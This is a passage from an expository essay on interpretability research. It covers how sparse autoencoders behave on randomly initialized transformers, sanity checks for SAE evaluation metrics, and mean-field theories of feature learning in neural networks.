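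One could also try an indirect argument. If networks that start near the edge of chaos learn simpler functions, perhaps their internals are easier to read. This doesn't follow, because networks that compute the same simple function can differ in how readable they are. Suppose that a network receives two bits, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and has to copy the first. Two ReLU neurons can do this in either of these ways:

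- Network A: h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), output = h₁
- Network B: h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1), output = (h₁ + h₂ − 1)/2

| x₁, x₂ | Neurons in A | Neurons in B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1 |

In network A, the first neuron equals the first bit, x₁. In network B, both neurons mix the two bits, and the first neuron has the same value for two inputs with different answers. An analyst can still recover x₁ from the sum of network B's neurons, but has to know to use the sum.

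A network can also compute a complex function with neurons that are each easy to describe. A random Boolean function of seven bits is about as complex as such a function can be, but a network can compute it with one neuron for each input that the function maps to 1. There are about 64 of these inputs, and each neuron responds to exactly one of them.

Larger models show a similar gap between performance and readability. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares ordinary transformers with ones that keep only the most active neurons at each step. For each of 100 neurons, a language model wrote a description based on the texts that activated it most, then used the description to guess which of 20 other texts activated it. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse transformer and 60.5% for an ordinary one with the same validation loss (chance is 50%). An ordinary transformer as wide as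 the sparse one scored 66.7%, so width explains little of the difference. A model's performance therefore doesn't determine how readable its neurons are, although models with equal loss may compute different functions. The difference here came from an architectural constraint that applied throughout training.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The second use, as a baseline, goes back to Poole and colleagues' description of the random network as a null model. A method for finding learned features should give different results on a trained network than on a random one, which has learned nothing.

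Researchers have tested this most directly with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A layer can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction and only a few features are active at once, an arrangement called superposition. An SAE tries to recover those directions. It takes the layer's activity x and computes

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E) and x̂ = W_D h + b_D,

where h has many more entries than x. Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of h at zero. Each entry of h is called a latent, and analysts treat it as a candidate feature. Because there can be tens of thousands of latents, a language model usually writes the descriptions and then scores them by predicting where each latent is active.

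In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three random versions. One used the weights from before training (step 0). The other two replaced each trained weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, but one also replaced the token embeddings and the other kept them. As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

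In the largest model, the scores for descriptions of trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in the smallest models. SAEs also often reconstructed the layer's activity similarly well in trained and random networks. A high average score is therefore not evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned.

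The latents themselves differed. In one random network, a latent responded to the word "small", whether the text was about dogs or software. In the trained network, a latent responded to words in phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured this difference using the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens, which is zero if a latent responds to a single token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model, while in the random versions it was generally lower and did not show the same rise. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

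### Replies and further baselines

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) responded in *SAEBench* with a comparison that used more kinds of measurement. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, with both its trained and its step-0 weights. As in the earlier work, automatic descriptions scored only slightly higher for the trained model.

Measures based on known concepts separated the two models better. Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to identify a concept such as a text's language or a person's profession. Another measure starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as profession and gender, and tests whether removing a few latents corrects it. SAEs from the trained model did much better on both. Latents from the random model did about as well as the layer's raw values, or worse.

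They also trained classifiers on the whole layer, without an SAE. These classifiers were right 94% of the time on the trained model and 84% on the random one. Training cut the error rate from 16% to 6%, but the random network already passed on much of the information needed for these tasks.

The random model scored better on one measure, which tests whether removing the latents for one concept damages only that concept's classifier. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this result, because classifiers on the random model are less accurate to begin with. They designed their benchmark to compare different SAEs on the same model, so the results where the trained model scored better also need some caution.

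The two groups disagree less than it might seem. Karvonen and colleagues cite the earlier work under its original title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but in the current version Heap and colleagues limit their claim to the metrics and say that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones. The size of that difference is still uncertain. Karvonen and colleagues tested only one layer of one model and used the step-0 network as their baseline. Heap and colleagues found that networks whose random weights matched the trained weights in size resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 network did, so such networks would be a harder baseline.

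In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reversed the design by using a trained language model and making part of the SAE random. In one version, they froze the decoder W_D, which contains the latents' directions, at its random starting values. In another, they froze the encoder W_E, which determines what activates each latent. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or above.

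On Gemma-2-2B, these baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 on automatic descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Causal editing tests whether changing some latents can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak.

However, most of the closest matches come from the soft-frozen version, which is less random than it sounds because it leaves a lot of room for learning. The cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. Two random directions in the layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, but a 37-degree turn can bring a soft-frozen direction to a cosine of 0.6 with a feature it was initially unrelated to.

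The fully frozen versions did worse on several measures. A frozen decoder scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on causal editing, and with a frozen encoder only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on automatic descriptions. The exception was sparse probing, where an SAE with a frozen decoder matched the fully trained one at 0.70 in one comparison. Among 73,728 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

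Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each data point was a sparse mixture of directions from a set of 3,200 in a 100-dimensional space, and some directions appeared far more often than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs.

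### How a random network preserves input structure

The correlation map may explain why an SAE can find readable latents in a random network. The map has a positive slope for both ReLU and tanh, so pairs of inputs that start out more similar than others remain so, even as the differences in similarity shrink. For example, in a very wide ReLU network at its critical point that reads one token at a time, two unrelated tokens whose embeddings have a correlation of 0 reach about 0.60 after three layers, while two similar tokens that start at 0.5 reach about 0.74. Two occurrences of the same token still have a correlation of 1. A latent that responds only to vectors very close to that token's vector will therefore respond only to that token, and a language model can easily describe it.

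The same reasoning explains the control result. When every occurrence of a token gets a fresh random vector, two occurrences of "small" are no more similar than "small" and "Tuesday", so no latent can single out the word.

Initialization theory also explains why latents in random networks stay simple. If "profit" and "revenue" have unrelated embeddings, a random network treats them like any other unrelated pair, whereas a trained layer can learn to represent them similarly.

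This explanation of the SAE results is an inference from the theory, and nobody has tested it. Pythia models also contain attention, which mixes tokens, and skip connections, which probably help by carrying each token's embedding upward. Heap and colleagues consider two possible causes without settling on one. A random network might preserve superposition already present in its input. If the input is a sparse mixture of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero, then multiplying by random weights gives Wx = (WD)z, the same mixture with new directions. The network might instead create sparse structure of its own. In their small experiments, random two-layer networks produced fairly sparse outputs even from Gaussian noise. The correlation map doesn't cover the second possibility, because it describes how similar two inputs are, not how sparse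 their representations are.

If the inference is right, the phase of a random network affects how it works as a baseline. In a deep chaotic network that reads one token at a time, two occurrences of the same token remain identical, but the correlation between any two different tokens approaches the same value, c*. Latents for single tokens would remain easy to find, but latents for groups of similar tokens would disappear. In a deep ordered network, all tokens have nearly the same vector, so an SAE would have to subtract what they share and magnify the tiny differences that remain. An analyst who compares a trained network with a random one should therefore report the variance of the random weights. Matching the trained variances, as Heap and colleagues did in two of their versions, is sensible because it keeps the size of the weights and removes only their learned arrangement.

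The theory also suggests a baseline that doesn't require an SAE. If one plots each input pair's correlation in one layer of a wide, plain random network against its correlation in the layer below, all the points should lie close to a single curve. Points far from the curve are evidence of learning. In the earlier example with images of a 3 and an 8, one learned pattern moved some correlations from 0.5 to 0.70 and others from 0.5 to −0.10. In a random layer of 1,000 neurons, chance would move them by only about 0.02. The plot would show which inputs training had brought together or pushed apart, but not which features the network used to do it.

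### Mean-field theory of trained networks

The mean-field theory of learning, which Dmitry and Lauren recommend, also replaces many neurons with an average, but the training data affect that average. They compare a neuron to a neighbourhood bakery, which depends on the economy but is too small to affect it, even though the economy is the sum of many such businesses. In the same way, the rest of the network determines how each neuron is likely to behave, and the neurons together must add up to that same network, a requirement called self-consistency.

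Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, give the equations for a network with one hidden layer. Its output is f(x) = g Σ a_i φ(w_i·x), where w_i and a_i are a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights and g is the output scale. The network trains by gradient descent with weight decay and added noise of strength κ. In the long run, a neuron's weights follow the distribution

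p(w, a) ∝ p₀(w, a) exp[ (g a/κ²) R(w) − (g² a²/2κ²) S(w) ].

Here p₀ is the Gaussian distribution of the initial weights. S(w), the neuron's mean squared output over the training examples, penalizes large outputs. R(w) is the average product of the neuron's output and the remaining error, y − f(x), so it favours neurons that help correct that error. Since f and the distribution of the neurons depend on each other, one solves for both by repeated substitution.

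If g is 1/√N and the width N goes to infinity, both terms in the exponent vanish. Each neuron then stays in the initial distribution p₀, which is the kernel regime. With a larger exponent, the data reshape the distribution, and the network learns features. The weight variance σ_w² still appears in p₀, but it now measures how strongly weight decay pulls the weights toward p₀ throughout training, rather than describing the starting weights.

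Göring and colleagues tested the theory on ReLU networks with 512 hidden neurons trained on sparse parity, a task in which the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of a few relevant inputs are active. The theory predicted roughly how many training examples a network needs before feature learning begins, meaning that its neurons start to align with the task. But it greatly underestimated how quickly generalization improves beyond that point. In the real networks, a few neurons that happened to start with better alignment grew fastest and reduced the error for all the others, most of which stayed near their initial state. When Göring and colleagues gave each input its own adjustable weight variance, the theory matched the measured learning curves.

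Dmitry and Lauren's worked example shows self-consistency directly. They trained a wide network with one hidden layer on a function of two inputs, so each neuron's incoming weights are a point in the plane. After training, the points formed a clover leaf instead of the round Gaussian cloud of a random network. They then trained 2,048 new neurons separately, each responding to the finished network but not to the other new neurons. Together, the new neurons formed the same clover leaf and had a loss very similar to the original network's. When they instead used a finished network closer to the kernel regime, the new neurons did not match it.

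This example recovers the distribution of the neurons but doesn't explain an algorithm. For an example that does, Dmitry and Lauren point to work by Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel on modular addition. Neel Nanda and colleagues had reverse engineered a small transformer and found that it solves this task with trigonometric functions. The mean-field equations for a two-layer network produce the trigonometric solution without anyone putting it in, and they predict what fraction of the data the network needs before it switches from memorizing to generalizing.

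Dmitry Vaintrob's follow-up post, *generalization and infinite width*, extends the idea to deeper networks. It describes neurons as having "jobs", where the weight between two neurons depends only on their jobs and a random element. Many neurons can share a job. For example, replacing every hidden neuron with ten copies and dividing every weight out of a hidden neuron by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. The number of jobs is therefore a better measure of the mechanism's complexity than the number of neurons. Vaintrob and Kaarel Hänni proved that, for networks of a fixed depth, a task that a moderately wide network can learn from a reasonable amount of data remains learnable at infinite width under this scaling.

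The theory describes a hidden layer by how similar its representations of different inputs are, and rotating the whole layer doesn't change these similarities. It can therefore predict which inputs a layer represents similarly, but not which neurons or directions carry a feature. An analyst would still need something like an SAE to find readable directions, and a random baseline to check them against.

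The theory has other limits. Vaintrob and Hänni's proof concerns an idealized form of learning instead of ordinary gradient descent, and its bounds become useless for deep networks. Dmitry and Lauren expect the theory to work best for shallow mechanisms. It can also fail in narrower networks, where a single neuron may have a role no other neuron shares.

Vaintrob conjectures that a large model consists of many small circuits, each simple enough that the model's width is effectively infinite for it. If so, mean-field theory could describe these circuits one at a time. The supporting examples are small networks on artificial tasks, and the conjecture remains untested on large language models. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* is more favourable to this research than its author had been before, but it still describes a theory of which features a network learns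 as "far from established".
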